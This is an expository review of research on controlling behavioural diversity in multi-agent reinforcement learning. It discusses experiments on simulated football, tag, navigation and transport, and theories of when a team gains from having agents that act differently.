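Bettini and colleagues first trained the teams without opponents, then introduced opponents and gradually increased their speed, the quality of their decisions and the precision of their movements. Every team learned to score without opponents, whatever its level of diversity, and differences between the teams appeared only after opponents were introduced.

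This schedule may have helped create the local optimum. Without opponents, nobody needs to defend, so the team loses nothing by sending every player to the ball. The reward for moving the ball forward encourages the same habit. Once opponents can take the ball and score, the team has to unlearn a strategy that had worked well.

Teams with a shared policy mostly failed to do so. Their players moved in a tight group and pushed the ball forward by force of numbers. If an opponent got past them, nobody was left to defend. The players were rarely in the same situation, so a shared policy could have sent the one nearest the ball after it and kept the others back. Their failure is therefore better evidence of a local optimum than failure in a task like Pac-Men, where identical observations prevent a shared policy from dividing up the work at all.

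### Results at different levels

Bettini and colleagues report an average score that ranges from −1 to 1. The score is 1 if a team gets a goal in every match, −1 if its opponents do, and 0 if the two are equally successful.

In two-a-side matches without kicking, the best target was an SND of 0.2. Targets of 0.1 and 0.5 did worse, which is consistent with the invented game, where a requirement could be too weak to help. Kicking gives players more actions in which to differ, and in matches that allowed it the best target was 0.75. The team with this target also recovered fastest when strong opponents arrived. In both versions, unconstrained teams did better than teams with a shared policy but worse than the best teams with a set SND.

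In five-a-side matches without kicking, teams with controlled diversity scored about 1 on average, and teams with a shared policy scored 0.75. A score of 0.75 could mean that a team won 75% of its matches and drew the rest, or won 87.5% and lost the rest. With kicking, teams with controlled diversity again did best. Players whose diversity was unconstrained became extremely different from one another and failed to learn the task.

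The target therefore played a different role in football than in tag, where the successful target was twice the diversity that emerged without control. In football, the unconstrained teams became more diverse than the best controlled ones, so the target held diversity down. Bettini and colleagues think unconstrained players missed the benefit of learning common skills together. That is a good reason to limit diversity, but it has little to do with escaping a habit of chasing the ball, which the unconstrained two-a-side teams had at least partly overcome. The evidence for escape comes mainly from the comparison with shared policies.

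All these averages come from only three seeds, with 480 matches for each. The matches give a precise score for each trained team, but they don't measure how much the outcome of training varies. This is a particular problem if some runs get stuck and others don't. If two methods each had an even chance of getting stuck, and each was run three times, one would appear to escape more often in 69% of comparisons, and by at least two runs in 22%. The study also tested several controlled levels of diversity, which gave controlled teams more chances of a good result than teams with a shared policy. It took about 7,000 hours of GPU time, mostly for football, which may explain why there weren't more runs.

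### Passing, blocking and goalkeeping

Recordings of the diverse teams show players who left the ball to a team-mate. The table describes the main strategies.

| Strategy | Match | What the players did |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing pass | Two-a-side, no kicking | One player ran towards the goal without the ball. The other dribbled past an opponent in the corner and got the ball across for the first to score. |
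| Through pass | Two-a-side, kicking | One player kicked the ball to where its team-mate was about to be, and the team-mate scored. |
| Blocking | Two-a-side | One player stood in an opponent's way while the other went for the ball. The game has no penalty for collisions. |
| Last-second save | Two-a-side | When the team lost the ball, one player ran back along the side of the pitch and stopped an opponent who was about to score. |
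| 2-2-1 formation | Five-a-side | One player led the attack, with two lines of two players behind. |
| Through pass | Five-a-side, kicking | Players spread out around the opponents, and one passed between them to a team-mate with an open goal. |

A goalkeeper also emerged in five-a-side teams, both with and without kicking, although all the players had identical bodies. It stayed near its own goal and made several saves when opponents broke through. The behavioural distances between pairs of players showed that it behaved very differently from the other four. In the version without kicking, Bettini and colleagues calculated that the goalkeeper would have headed back towards its own goal from every team-mate's position.

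They write that a team with a shared policy could not develop this role, because all its players must act alike in the same situation. This is true of a goalkeeper who returns to goal from anywhere on the pitch. But a shared policy could still make the player closest to the team's own goal stay there, which would give the team some of the same protection.

A diversity target doesn't specify passing or goalkeeping, so the players found these strategies through the task reward. The target only made it harder for all of them to do the same thing. Bettini and colleagues compare it to a coach who encourages children to stop crowding round the ball. The recordings are a selection, though, and don't show how often diverse teams passed or how many developed a goalkeeper.

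### Players with different bodies

In the five-a-side experiment where players differed in size and speed, teams with higher diversity targets coped better as opponents grew stronger. Players with a target of 0.2 also kept their roles in an unfamiliar line-up, while those with a shared policy did not.

The roles lasted because each deviation belongs to a particular player. Individual networks provide this advantage whether or not anyone sets the level of diversity. Bettini and colleagues illustrate it with recordings and behavioural distances. These show that the roles lasted, but not how many more matches the team won as a result.

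### Ten thousand matches

Finally, Bettini and colleagues ran 10,000 matches between their best five-a-side team with a diversity target of 0.2 and their best team with a shared policy. Neither had met such an opponent during training. The diverse team won 50.6% of the matches. It also had more possession, spent more time in the other team's half and spread its attacks more widely across the pitch.

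The size of this advantage depends on the number of draws. If there were none, the diverse team won 5,060 matches and lost 4,940, a margin that could be due to chance. If a fifth of the matches were draws, it lost only 2,940.

Comparing only the best teams also affects what the result means. Both scored about 1 against the scripted opponents, although shared policies averaged only 0.75 in the non-kicking version. So at least one team with a shared policy learned to beat the script almost every time. Either it avoided the local optimum, or crowding round the ball was good enough against those opponents. The average difference between the two kinds of team may come largely from how often training goes badly, which a contest between the best of each can't measure.

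The 10,000 matches also involved only one team of each kind. They compare those two teams precisely, but another pair trained from different seeds might give a different result. Bettini and colleagues suggest that the diverse team won because its training data were more varied and prepared it better for an unfamiliar opponent. But its strategy may just have worked well against a team that leaves its goal undefended. A tournament between all the trained teams, including the unconstrained ones, would help distinguish these explanations.

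## What can be learned by training the same team at several levels?

A researcher who trains the same team at several levels of diversity can see how the reward changes with the level and in which situations the agents learn to differ. Recordings of the teams also suggest which strategies emerge at each level, but interpreting the recordings takes much more judgement.

### Running the experiment

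The researcher keeps the task, learning algorithm and networks fixed and picks a series of target SNDs, usually starting at zero. They train a new team from scratch at each target, with several seeds, and train other teams without any constraint. They then compare the teams' rewards, measured SNDs and rollouts.

In the code that Bettini published with DiCo, one command can start nine training runs by combining the targets −1, 0 and 0.3 with the seeds 0, 1 and 2. A target of −1 leaves the team unconstrained. All nine runs use the same networks, and only the rescaling differs between targets.

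Training the same team at several diversity targets resembles a dose-response experiment. The target is the dose, the reward is the response, and measuring SND confirms that each team reached its target. Using more than two targets helps because the reward may rise up to some level of diversity and then fall. In the two-a-side football matches without kicking, for example, a target of 0.2 beat both 0.1 and 0.5.

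Setting the level of diversity also helps to separate cause from effect. Suppose a researcher trained 50 unconstrained teams and found that the more diverse ones earned more reward. Diversity might have raised the reward, or the teams that happened to learn well might have developed distinct roles as a result. If the researcher sets the level before training starts, the second explanation no longer applies.

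The unconstrained teams have no set diversity level, so their SND is a result of training. Comparing a target with this SND shows whether the target makes the agents more or less diverse than they would otherwise be.

Two things still complicate the comparison. The target also changes the data a team learns from, because teams that behave differently meet different situations. And a low reward at some level can mean either that no good policy exists there or that training failed to find one. To tell these apart, a researcher could take a team that did well at a neighbouring level, switch it to the target in question and train it further. If it then did better than the teams trained from scratch at that target, a better policy must have existed that their training failed to find.

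### Mapping where the agents differ

SND is an average over many observations, so two teams with the same SND may differ in quite different situations. Bettini and colleagues therefore also calculate diversity at a single observation, $o$:

$$\mathrm{SND}_o(o)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}W_2\bigl(\pi_i(o),\pi_j(o)\bigr)$$

For two robots, the team's diversity is the distance between their action distributions. In the two-goal task, called Multi-Agent Navigation in the paper, a robot observes only where the goals are relative to itself. With the goals fixed, one can therefore calculate what both robots would do at every position on the surface. Colouring each position by the distance between their action distributions gives a map of the team's diversity.

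Bettini and colleagues trained pairs of robots with IPPO at a range of targets, with four seeds for each. At low targets, the robots had to act much alike everywhere, and they converged between the goals. Bettini and colleagues explain this as minimising the team's distance from the goals, but that doesn't fully account for why robots with a target of zero settled at the midpoint. If the goals are 2 apart, two robots at the midpoint are each 1 away from their own goals, while two robots at the first goal are 0 and 2 away, so the total is 2 in both cases. The total is the same anywhere on the straight line between the goals, so something about the way the robots learn probably favours the midpoint.

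The reward rose with the target, and the robots differed most in the area between the goals, where they have to go in opposite directions. The maps began to look like a cross, probably because each force has a horizontal and a vertical component. Suppose the goals are at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and each robot pushes towards its own goal with a strength of 1 in each component.

| Position | First robot's force | Second robot's force | Distance |
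|---|---|---|---|
| Between the goals, (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | 2.83 |
| Above the goals, (0, 3) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | 2 |
| To the right of the goals, (3, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| In the top right corner, (3, 3) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | 0 |

The robots' horizontal forces differ throughout a vertical strip between the goals, and their vertical forces differ throughout a horizontal strip. The strips form a cross, and the differences are largest where the strips overlap. The robots act alike in all four corners. If they pushed straight towards their goals with a total strength of 1, the distance between their actions at (0, 3) would be only 0.69, so the arms of the cross would fade away from the centre.

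Unconstrained teams had more irregular maps, sometimes with large differences in places where they were not useful. With a fixed target, such differences leave less diversity for places where the robots need it, but an unconstrained team has no such limit. A target of 1.5 was too high for stable training, and the differences were spread almost evenly over the map.

A map gives every position the same weight, whereas SND weights situations by how often they occur. An area of high diversity may therefore be somewhere the robots rarely go, where their policies have had little training. Each map also applies to only one placement of the goals, which is a minor problem when an observation consists of four numbers, two for each goal. A football player also observes the ball and all the opponents, so a flat map could show only what happens when that player moves and everything else stays still.

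### Two robots with the same goal

In another version of the task, both robots had the same goal, so the best policy was to act alike. Bettini and colleagues trained teams at diversity targets of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1, and without a constraint, using four seeds for each setting. As the target rose, the reward fell and training became less stable. The teams with a target of 0 did best. At a target of 1, only one robot reached the goal, because the other had to behave completely differently.

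At every level above zero, the robots learned to act more alike near the goal and less alike farther away. This gets harder as the target rises. As an invented example, suppose the robots spend a fifth of their time travelling and the rest at the goal, where they act alike. To meet a target of 0.1, they have to differ by 0.5 while travelling, which they can do by veering to opposite sides of the direct route. If each pushes with a strength of 1 and their forces are $\delta$ apart, they approach the goal at $\sqrt{1-\delta^2/4}$ of their full speed.

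| Target SND | Difference needed while travelling | Speed towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 97% |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 66% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | Impossible at this strength |
| 1 | 5 | Impossible at this strength |

A low diversity target barely reduces performance, but performance falls quickly as the target rises further. At targets of 0.4 and above, these robots would have to spend longer away from the goal or act differently once they arrived. In the real experiment, the levels at which this happens depend on how much time the robots spend travelling and how hard they can push.

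On the paper's website, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok write that higher diversity targets make the agents find "creative strategies" for achieving the same thing in different ways. In this task, however, the robots need such strategies only to meet the target, and none works better than both robots heading straight for the goal.

The unconstrained teams also learned to do this, but their SND kept changing during training, even though the task required no diversity. A single measurement of an unconstrained team's SND can therefore be a poor guide to how much diversity a task needs. The rewards at the different targets were a much clearer guide.

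### Finding out which agents differ

The table of pairwise distances shows which agents differ from each other. The one below comes from the three-goal version of the goal experiment by Bettini and colleagues, in which agents 1 and 2 shared a goal. The last column gives each agent's share of the total distance.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
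| **Agent 1** | 0 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 1.43 | 21% |
| **Agent 2** | 0.15 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 20% |
| **Agent 3** | 1.35 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.44 | 29% |
| **Agent 4** | 1.43 | 1.39 | 1.44 | 0 | 30% |

It is obvious from the table that agents 1 and 2 behave alike, but not from the team's SND of 1.18.

Comparing such tables across levels can help explain the rewards. In the rowboat task, Bettini and colleagues found that agents with the best target, 1.33, formed two pairs, with a distance of about 0 within each pair and about 2 between agents in different pairs. The other teams' tables were further from this ideal arrangement.

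Averaging the tables over several seeds works well for these tasks, because each agent has a fixed goal or a fixed side of the boat. Averaging can mislead when the agents divide up the roles themselves. Suppose one player in a team of five becomes a goalkeeper, with a behavioural distance of 1 from each of its four team-mates, who all play alike. If a different player takes this role in each of five training runs, the average distance is 0.4 for every pair. The averaged table would suggest five equally different players and no goalkeeper.

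This could easily happen in football. In Bettini and colleagues' recordings, the goalkeeper was player 3 in the non-kicking version and player 5 in the kicking version. One solution is to renumber the players in each run before averaging, for example in order of their share of the total distance.

### Putting every player in the same place

Football players are rarely in the same situation, so they may move differently only because of where they are. To separate a player's role from its location, Bettini and colleagues feed one player's observation to all five policies and draw the resulting actions as arrows starting from that player. If the players shared a policy, all the arrows would coincide. They make these drawings only for the version without kicking, where an action is just a push in some direction.

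In both versions, each player also has a colour that depends on how far its action is from what its team-mates would do in its place:

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}W_2\bigl(\pi_i(o_i),\pi_j(o_i)\bigr)$$

For example, suppose that at the goalkeeper's observation, its action is 2 away from what each of its four team-mates would do, and the team-mates all agree with each other. The goalkeeper's value is 2. If the goalkeeper disagrees with the others in the same way at a team-mate's observation, that team-mate's value is only 0.5, because its action differs from that of just one of the other four players. The diversity averaged over all ten pairs is 0.8 at both observations, so the colour makes an unusual player easier to spot than the pairwise average does.

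The finding that the goalkeeper would have headed back towards its goal from anywhere is based on the arrows. But a player's individual network learns mainly from that player's own experience. A goalkeeper that has rarely been near the opponents' goal has little training there, so the arrows there could be the network's extrapolation. A better test would be to start some matches with the goalkeeper far up the pitch and see whether it returns.

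### A skill that did not affect the reward

Measuring diversity can also show differences between teams that earn the same reward. In the Dynamic Passage task, two robots of different sizes, joined by a rod, must pass through two gaps in a wall to reach a goal on the other side. At first, both gaps are wide enough for either robot. Bettini and colleagues trained some pairs with a shared policy and others without constraints, using six seeds for each, and changed the width of one gap during training.

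| Training iterations | Width of the changing gap | Pairs with a shared policy | Unconstrained pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | Wide | Learned the task | Learned the task, with low SND |
| 100 to 700 | Too narrow for the larger robot | Reward fell to 0.5 | Reward fell to 0.5, then recovered as SND rose |
| 700 to 900 | Wide | Reward recovered | Reward as high as before the disruption, with high SND |
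| From 900 | Too narrow for the larger robot | Reward fell again | Reward did not fall |

A reward of 0.5 meant a pair succeeded in about half its attempts. The robots and gaps appear in a random order, so a pair that ignores size will presumably send the larger robot to the wide gap about half the time. The unconstrained pairs learned to send the larger robot there every time.

From iteration 700 to 900, both kinds of pair did equally well, although only the unconstrained pairs could cope if the gap narrowed again. Their high SND indicated this ability, but the reward did not. Bettini and colleagues call this a latent skill, and they had seen a similar effect when the wind dropped in their earlier flocking experiment.

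The skill lasted partly because the robots could not see that the gap had widened. Their observations include the positions of the gaps but not the sizes of the gaps or robots. Sending the larger robot to the other gap still worked, and the reward did not penalise it. Each iteration used 60,000 frames of experience, so the skill lasted through 12 million frames with little pressure to change. It would be a harder test if using the skill lowered the robots' reward while both gaps were wide, for example by making their route longer.

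The reward stayed high when the gap narrowed again, which proved that the robots had kept the skill. Their high SND alone didn't prove this, since they could have differed in ways unrelated to the gaps. The experiment compared only shared and unconstrained policies. Training more pairs with SND capped at several levels would show how much diversity the skill requires.

### Reading strategies from recordings

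A strategy that emerges at a set level of diversity depends on both the task and the target. Agents might never learn it without the target, and might abandon it if the researcher removed the target. For instance, the robot's failure to reach the shared goal at a target of 1 doesn't show how to navigate well. The ambushes in tag are more interesting because they came with almost twice the reward, but some of the chasers' behaviour may still have served only to meet the target.

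One way to check whether a strategy helps is to remove the diversity target after training and let the team continue learning. The team should keep a strategy that helps and gradually drop one that hurts performance and served only to meet the target. Habits that don't hurt performance could persist whether or not they help, as in Dynamic Passage.

Choosing and naming recordings also involves judgement. Bettini and colleagues compare one tag strategy to man-to-man marking and list it on their website as "Blocking". Both names suggest that the marking chaser's position helps to trap the evader. This may be true, but the chaser could be staying away from its partner mainly because the diversity target requires them to act differently.

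A recording can also make a rare manoeuvre look important. A manoeuvre that occurs in 1% of football matches has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in the 480 matches played for each seed, even though it contributes almost nothing to the team's results.

A single diversity level can produce several strategies, as the target of 0.6 did in tag. The three strategies there might have come from one versatile pair that adapted to different positions of the evader and obstacles. They might also have come from separately trained pairs that each learned only one strategy, in which case the strategy would depend on the seed, and repeating the experiment might produce a fourth.

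To learn which strategies emerge at each diversity level, a researcher would need to count strategies separately for each training run. More recordings of the same team can't replace more runs, because they all come from the same policies. A strategy that emerges in a fifth of all runs has a 41% chance of appearing in none of four runs, but only an 11% chance of appearing in none of ten.

Judgements of the recordings would be more reliable if the people making them did not know the teams' targets. They could define the strategies in advance, label a random sample of recordings independently and compare their labels. Two people who each labelled 70% of recordings "chase" and 30% "ambush" at random would agree on 58% of them, so agreement on 80% is only about half of the possible improvement over chance. Some strategies could be measured instead of labelled, for example by the share of time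 that the two chasers spend on opposite sides of the evader.

None of this shows that a strategy causes the higher reward. To test that, the researcher has to change one agent's behaviour and see how the team's results change. Removing the agent's deviation in DiCo, so that it follows the shared network alone, seems an easy way to do this, but the result is hard to interpret because the same behaviour can be divided between the shared network and the deviations in many ways.

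Suppose two agents respond to an observation with forces of 1 and −1, and the rescaling factor is 1. The shared network might output 0, with deviations of 1 and −1, or it might output 1, with deviations of 0 and −2. The agents' behaviour and SND are the same in both cases. But if the researcher removes the second agent's deviation, its force becomes 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the result of the test depends on how training arbitrarily split the forces between the shared network and the deviations.

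It is safer to replace the agent's whole policy with a team-mate's. In football, the goalkeeper could keep its body and starting position but follow an attacker's policy. If the team then conceded many more goals, the goalkeeper's behaviour must have been protecting it. A score that hardly changed would mean that the team's success came from something else.

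## Which tasks reward diversity, and which punish it?

Diversity helps when a team has several jobs and each goes better with one agent's full attention than with a little from everyone. It hurts when the agents have to combine their efforts, for example to push a heavy object. Amir and colleagues (ICLR 2026) developed a mathematical theory of when differences between agents can raise a team's reward.

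### Dividing effort among tasks

In the theory, $N$ equally capable agents each have one unit of effort to divide among $M$ tasks. Agent $i$ gives task $j$ an amount $r_{ij}$. An inner function $T$ turns all the effort on a task into a score, and an outer function $U$ combines the scores into the team's reward:

$$R=U\bigl(T(r_{11},\dots,r_{N1}),\,\dots,\,T(r_{1M},\dots,r_{NM})\bigr)$$

Swapping two agents or two tasks makes no difference to the reward, and extra effort never lowers it. The heterogeneity gain is the best reward the team can get when its agents may divide their effort differently, minus the best it can get when they must all divide it in the same way:

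$$\Delta R=R_{\mathrm{het}}-R_{\mathrm{hom}}$$

For example, suppose two robots guard two doors. Each door's safety score is the largest share of attention that either robot gives it, so the inner function is the maximum. The building is only as safe as its weaker door, so the outer function is the minimum. If both robots give a share $c$ of their attention to the first door and the rest to the second, the doors score $c$ and $1-c$, and the lower score is at most 1/2. If each robot guards a different door, both doors score 1. The heterogeneity gain is therefore 1/2.

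The table gives the same calculation for other combinations of functions. In each cell, the left number is the best reward for two agents that act alike, and the right number is the reward when each agent puts all its effort into a different task.

| | Inner minimum | Inner mean | Inner maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outer minimum** | 0.5 → 0 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 1 |
| **Outer mean** | 0.5 → 0 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 1 |
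| **Outer maximum** | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0.5 | 1 → 1 |

Only two combinations have a heterogeneity gain, and both use the maximum as the inner function. With $M$ tasks and at least $M$ agents, the gain in both cases is $1-1/M$.

In the other seven cases, the gain is 0. It can't be negative, because agents that may differ can also choose to act alike. But forcing them to specialise would lower the reward in four of these cases and make no difference in the other three, so you can't tell from a gain of 0 whether a diversity target will lower the reward.

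The gains change if each agent must give all its effort to one task. Agents that act alike can then cover only one of the two tasks, so the left-hand numbers in the top row fall to 0, and the gain with an outer minimum becomes 1 for an inner maximum and 0.5 for an inner mean. These figures assume that agents make fixed choices. Two agents whose shared policy picked a task at random would cover both tasks half the time, halving the gains.

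### The shape of the reward

The general results depend on Schur-convexity. A function is Schur-convex if it never falls when the same total is spread less evenly, and strictly Schur-convex if it always rises. For example, the sum of squares is strictly Schur-convex, and rises from 1/2 to 1 when efforts change from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0). A function is Schur-concave if it never falls when the total is spread more evenly. The sum of square roots is Schur-concave, and falls from 1.41 to 1 for the same change in efforts. A plain sum stays the same however the total is spread, so it is both.

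Amir and colleagues prove that a team has a heterogeneity gain if the inner function is strictly Schur-convex and the outer function rises whenever any task's score rises. The exception is when agents that act alike do best by putting all their effort into a single task.

The proof starts from the best way for identical agents to divide their effort and then lets them specialise without changing the total effort on any task. For instance, if three agents each give 2/3 of their effort to one task and 1/3 to another, two could instead work only on the first task and one only on the second. The effort on each task is then spread less evenly across the agents, which raises the scores and therefore the reward.

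The exception arises easily, for example when the inner function is the sum of squares and the outer function is a plain sum. Two agents can then earn 2 either by both working on the same task or by specialising, so specialising brings no gain. If the outer function is instead the sum of square roots, agents that act alike earn at most 1.41, while specialists still earn 2.

If the inner function is Schur-concave, the gain is always 0. For any way the agents divide their effort, they could all switch to the team's average division. Each task would receive the same total effort, spread evenly across the agents, so no task's score would fall. This argument requires effort to be divisible, so an inner mean can still produce a gain when each agent must choose a single task.

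Diversity also brings no gain if the task scores always add up to the same total and the outer function is strictly Schur-convex. The best result is then for one task to have the whole total, which identical agents can achieve by all working on that task.

Amir and colleagues also calculate gains for functions between the minimum and the maximum. One such function is softmax, used here as a weighted average whose parameter $t$ determines how much the larger values count. It equals the mean when $t$ is 0 and approaches the maximum as $t$ rises and the minimum as it falls. If the inner function is a softmax with a positive $t$, the outer function is the mean or a softmax with a negative parameter, and there are as many tasks as agents, then

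$$\Delta R\;\geq\;\frac{e^t}{e^t+N-1}-\frac{1}{N}$$

For two agents, this guarantees a gain of 0.23 when $t$ is 1 and 0.45 when $t$ is 3.

Two well-known games show that the value of diversity can depend on whether each agent can divide its effort. In a team version of Colonel Blotto, several colonels divide their troops among battlefields. Only the total number of troops at each battlefield counts, so the colonels gain nothing by having different plans. In level-based foraging, agents collect an item of food if enough of them gather at it. Only the total counts here too, but an agent can't be in two places at once. If each item takes two agents, a team of four can collect two items at once by splitting into pairs, which agents that all act alike can't do. But if all four went to different items, they would collect nothing, so a team in this game can also be too diverse.

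### Testing the theory

Amir and colleagues tested these predictions by using MAPPO to train teams whose agents had separate networks and teams whose agents shared one. The measured gain is the difference between the two kinds of team's rewards. The simplest test was a matrix game, in which agents observe nothing and divide their effort among the tasks in a single step.

In Multi-goal-capture, agents move towards goals, and their effort on a goal depends on how close they are to it. With an inner maximum over agents and an outer minimum over goals, every goal needs an agent nearby. With an inner minimum and an outer maximum, all the agents should go to the same goal.

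In 2v2 Tag, two chasers pursue two scripted evaders. A chaser's effort on an evader is 0 until it catches that evader and 1 afterwards. With an inner maximum over chasers and an outer minimum over evaders, the chasers earn a reward only after catching both evaders.

The table shows the average gains over nine seeds. The matrix games had four agents and four tasks.

| Outer function | Inner function | Matrix game, divisible effort | Matrix game, one task per agent | Multi-goal-capture | 2v2 Tag |
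|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Maximum | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 3.47 |
| Mean | Maximum | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Minimum | Mean | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1.68 |
| Maximum | Minimum | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Maximum | Mean | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Maximum | Maximum | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.30 |

For the three combinations not in the table, every gain was within 0.03 of zero.

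In the matrix game with one task per agent, the results match the theory exactly. With divisible effort, the theory predicts 0.75 for the top two rows, slightly more than the teams achieved. In the other two tasks, the theory predicts which combinations will produce a gain but not its size, because the agents also have to learn to move.

The predictions held up well there too, though the evidence from 2v2 Tag is weak. The gain of 0.36 in that task had a standard deviation of 1.44 across the nine seeds, so it could easily be due to chance. The task also doesn't quite fit the theory, because a chaser that has caught one evader can go on to catch the other, so it doesn't have a fixed amount of effort to divide.

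A football drill gives better evidence that the reward's shape causes the gain, because only the reward changed between versions. Two learning players faced one scripted opponent. On top of the usual reward for moving the ball towards the goal, they earned a reward for staying close to the ball and the opponent. An inner maximum let one player take the ball while the other blocked the opponent, and the gain was 1.76 with an outer minimum and 1.18 with an outer mean. When both functions were the mean or both were the minimum, the gain was close to 0. Each version had six seeds. At least in this drill, the benefit of diversity came from how the reward counted the players' contributions rather than from football itself.

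Amir and colleagues also built an algorithm, Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS), that looks for rewards with a large gain. It trains two teams on the same task, one with separate networks and one with a shared network, and measures the difference between their returns. It then calculates how a small change in the task's parameters would affect this difference, and adjusts the parameters to increase it. The calculation runs backwards through the whole simulation, so the simulator has to be differentiable.

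In Multi-goal-capture, HetGPS started with the mean as both the inner and the outer function and could adjust the softmax parameter of each. Over 13 seeds, it moved the inner function towards the maximum and the outer function towards the minimum, as the theory predicts. Three more runs started from the opposite arrangement, with parameters of −5 for the inner function and 5 for the outer one. HetGPS still reached the predicted arrangement, with final parameters averaging about 23 and −17, respectively.

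HetGPS also found the predicted shapes in a family of functions that raise each value to a power and add the results. But the theory already covered both families, so these searches confirm it without extending it to other kinds of reward. Amir and colleagues note that some tasks, such as several robots handling one object, may not fit a theory about dividing effort.

### What the agents can observe

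The theory compares ways of dividing effort, while the experiments compare separate networks with a shared one. These comparisons agree in the matrix game, where the agents observe nothing and a shared network gives them all the same output. They can disagree when the agents' observations differ.

Amir and colleagues showed this by giving the agents in Multi-goal-capture a sensor that detects nearby team-mates. The reward required an agent at every goal. In experiments with four seeds, the measured gain shrank as the sensor's range increased from 0 to 0.35, until a shared policy could also learn the best behaviour. With the sensor, two agents can follow the same rule, such as "if your team-mate is on your left, take the goal on the right", and still go to different goals.

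Amir and colleagues call such agents behaviourally heterogeneous because they do different things. But their SND is zero, like that of the corridor robots with a shared policy. So even if a task has a large heterogeneity gain in theory, the team needs a diversity target above zero only if the observations don't give the agents enough information to divide up the work.

### Learning to act alike

If the best policy is for every agent to act alike, agents with separate policies can reach it in principle, but each has to learn it separately. In Multi-goal-capture, teams with separate networks did slightly worse than those with a shared network when all the agents had to go to the same goal. Amir and colleagues attribute the difference to slower learning and expect more training to remove it. The difference was larger when eight chasers pursued three evaders and catching any one of them was enough.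 Separate networks lowered the reward by 3.71 on average in that task, though results varied widely across the eight seeds.

Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) show the same problem more clearly in *HyperMARL*. They trained teams on two games, one that rewards agents for choosing different actions and one that rewards them for choosing the same action. Each game lasts ten steps, and the agents can see what everyone did before. The table shows average scores over ten seeds, where 1 is the best possible.

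| Agents | Different actions: separate policies | Different actions: shared policy | Same action: separate policies | Same action: shared policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

In the game that rewards agents for choosing the same action, the heterogeneity gain is 0, since 16 separate policies can all choose the same one. Yet after 10,000 training steps these policies scored only 0.07, while the shared policy scored 1. Separate policies can therefore do much worse in training even when they can represent the best solution.

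When agents must choose different actions, the advantage of separate policies in the largest team may come only from not all choosing the same action. The shared policy's scores are about 1 divided by the number of agents, which suggests that the score is the fraction of the actions that at least one agent chose. If so, 16 agents choosing at random would score 0.64, the same as the separate policies. In the smaller teams, separate policies clearly learned something.

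Tessera and colleagues also tried a shared policy with a label for each agent. It scored between the other two in every case, with 0.13 for choosing different actions and 0.55 for choosing the same action in teams of 16. The labelled policy did better at choosing different actions when it received the label without observations. When the network received both, updates that helped one agent tended to undo those that helped another. This may be why the labelled team in the Pac-Men task learned slowly.

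### Pushing together

Bettini and colleagues tested a diversity target on a task where they expected little need for diversity. In Reverse Transport, four agents start inside a large square package and have to push it to a goal. They all earn the same reward for moving it towards the goal. The researchers trained the agents with IDDPG, using three seeds for each setting.

| Target SND | Result |
|---|---|
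| 0 | Reached the best reward fastest |
| 0.1 | About the same as a target of 0 |
| None | Became more diverse and learned more slowly |
| 1.2 | Did worse than the unconstrained team |

Here the unconstrained agents became too different and limiting their diversity helped, whereas in tag the unconstrained chasers were too similar. The unconstrained team was probably slower because nothing limited how much its agents' behaviour could differ. Having individual networks doesn't explain the slowness, since the team with a target of 0.1 had the same kinds of network.

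Simple geometry suggests why 0.1 was harmless and 1.2 was not. Suppose no agent can push with a strength of more than 1. The more the agents' pushes differ, the more they cancel out. For four agents with deterministic policies and an SND of $s$, the average push in any useful direction is at most

$$\sqrt{1-\tfrac{3}{8}s^2}$$

of the maximum. This is 99.8% for an SND of 0.1 but only 68% for an SND of 1.2. Because the loss depends on the square of the SND, a little diversity costs almost nothing. Bettini and colleagues think a small amount might even be preferable to none, because it could make a team more resilient. They found a similar pattern when two robots had to navigate to the same goal.

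### Bottlenecks

The theory about dividing effort concerns only the reward, and Amir and colleagues leave open how the layout of the environment affects the value of diversity. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, using Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two agents make and deliver soups. Each agent can make soups from start to finish, or the two can specialise, for example with one fetching ingredients and the other serving.

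Their prediction depends on how much faster the work would go if a second agent did the whole job alongside the first. Suppose step $i$ takes a fraction $f_i$ of the time, and let $s_i$ be 2 if both agents can do that step at once and 1 if there is room for only one. The speed-up is

$$S=\frac{1}{\sum_i f_i/s_i}$$

If there is room for both agents at every step, the speed-up is 2, and they may as well make separate soups. If 40% of the work happens at a single pot, the speed-up falls to 1/(0.4 + 0.3) = 1.43. The agents would often wait for each other, so it may be better for one of them to do something else. Narrow passages have a similar effect.

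In the first experiment, agents specialised more when the predicted speed-up was lower, though the correlation was moderate. The prediction was much more accurate in a second experiment that controlled for the number of possible situations in the kitchen. As this number grew, agents tended to specialise even when each making its own soups would have been more efficient. This is further evidence that agents without a set level of diversity don't reliably find the level that suits the task.

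Mieczkowski and colleagues measure specialisation by how often each agent does each job, such as picking up onions, so a team that is specialised in this sense may still have an SND of zero.

### Temporary diversity

The heterogeneity gain compares the best rewards that two kinds of team can achieve. Amir and colleagues point out that it doesn't predict what a learning algorithm will find. In particular, it doesn't show whether temporary diversity could help a team find a solution in which everyone acts alike.

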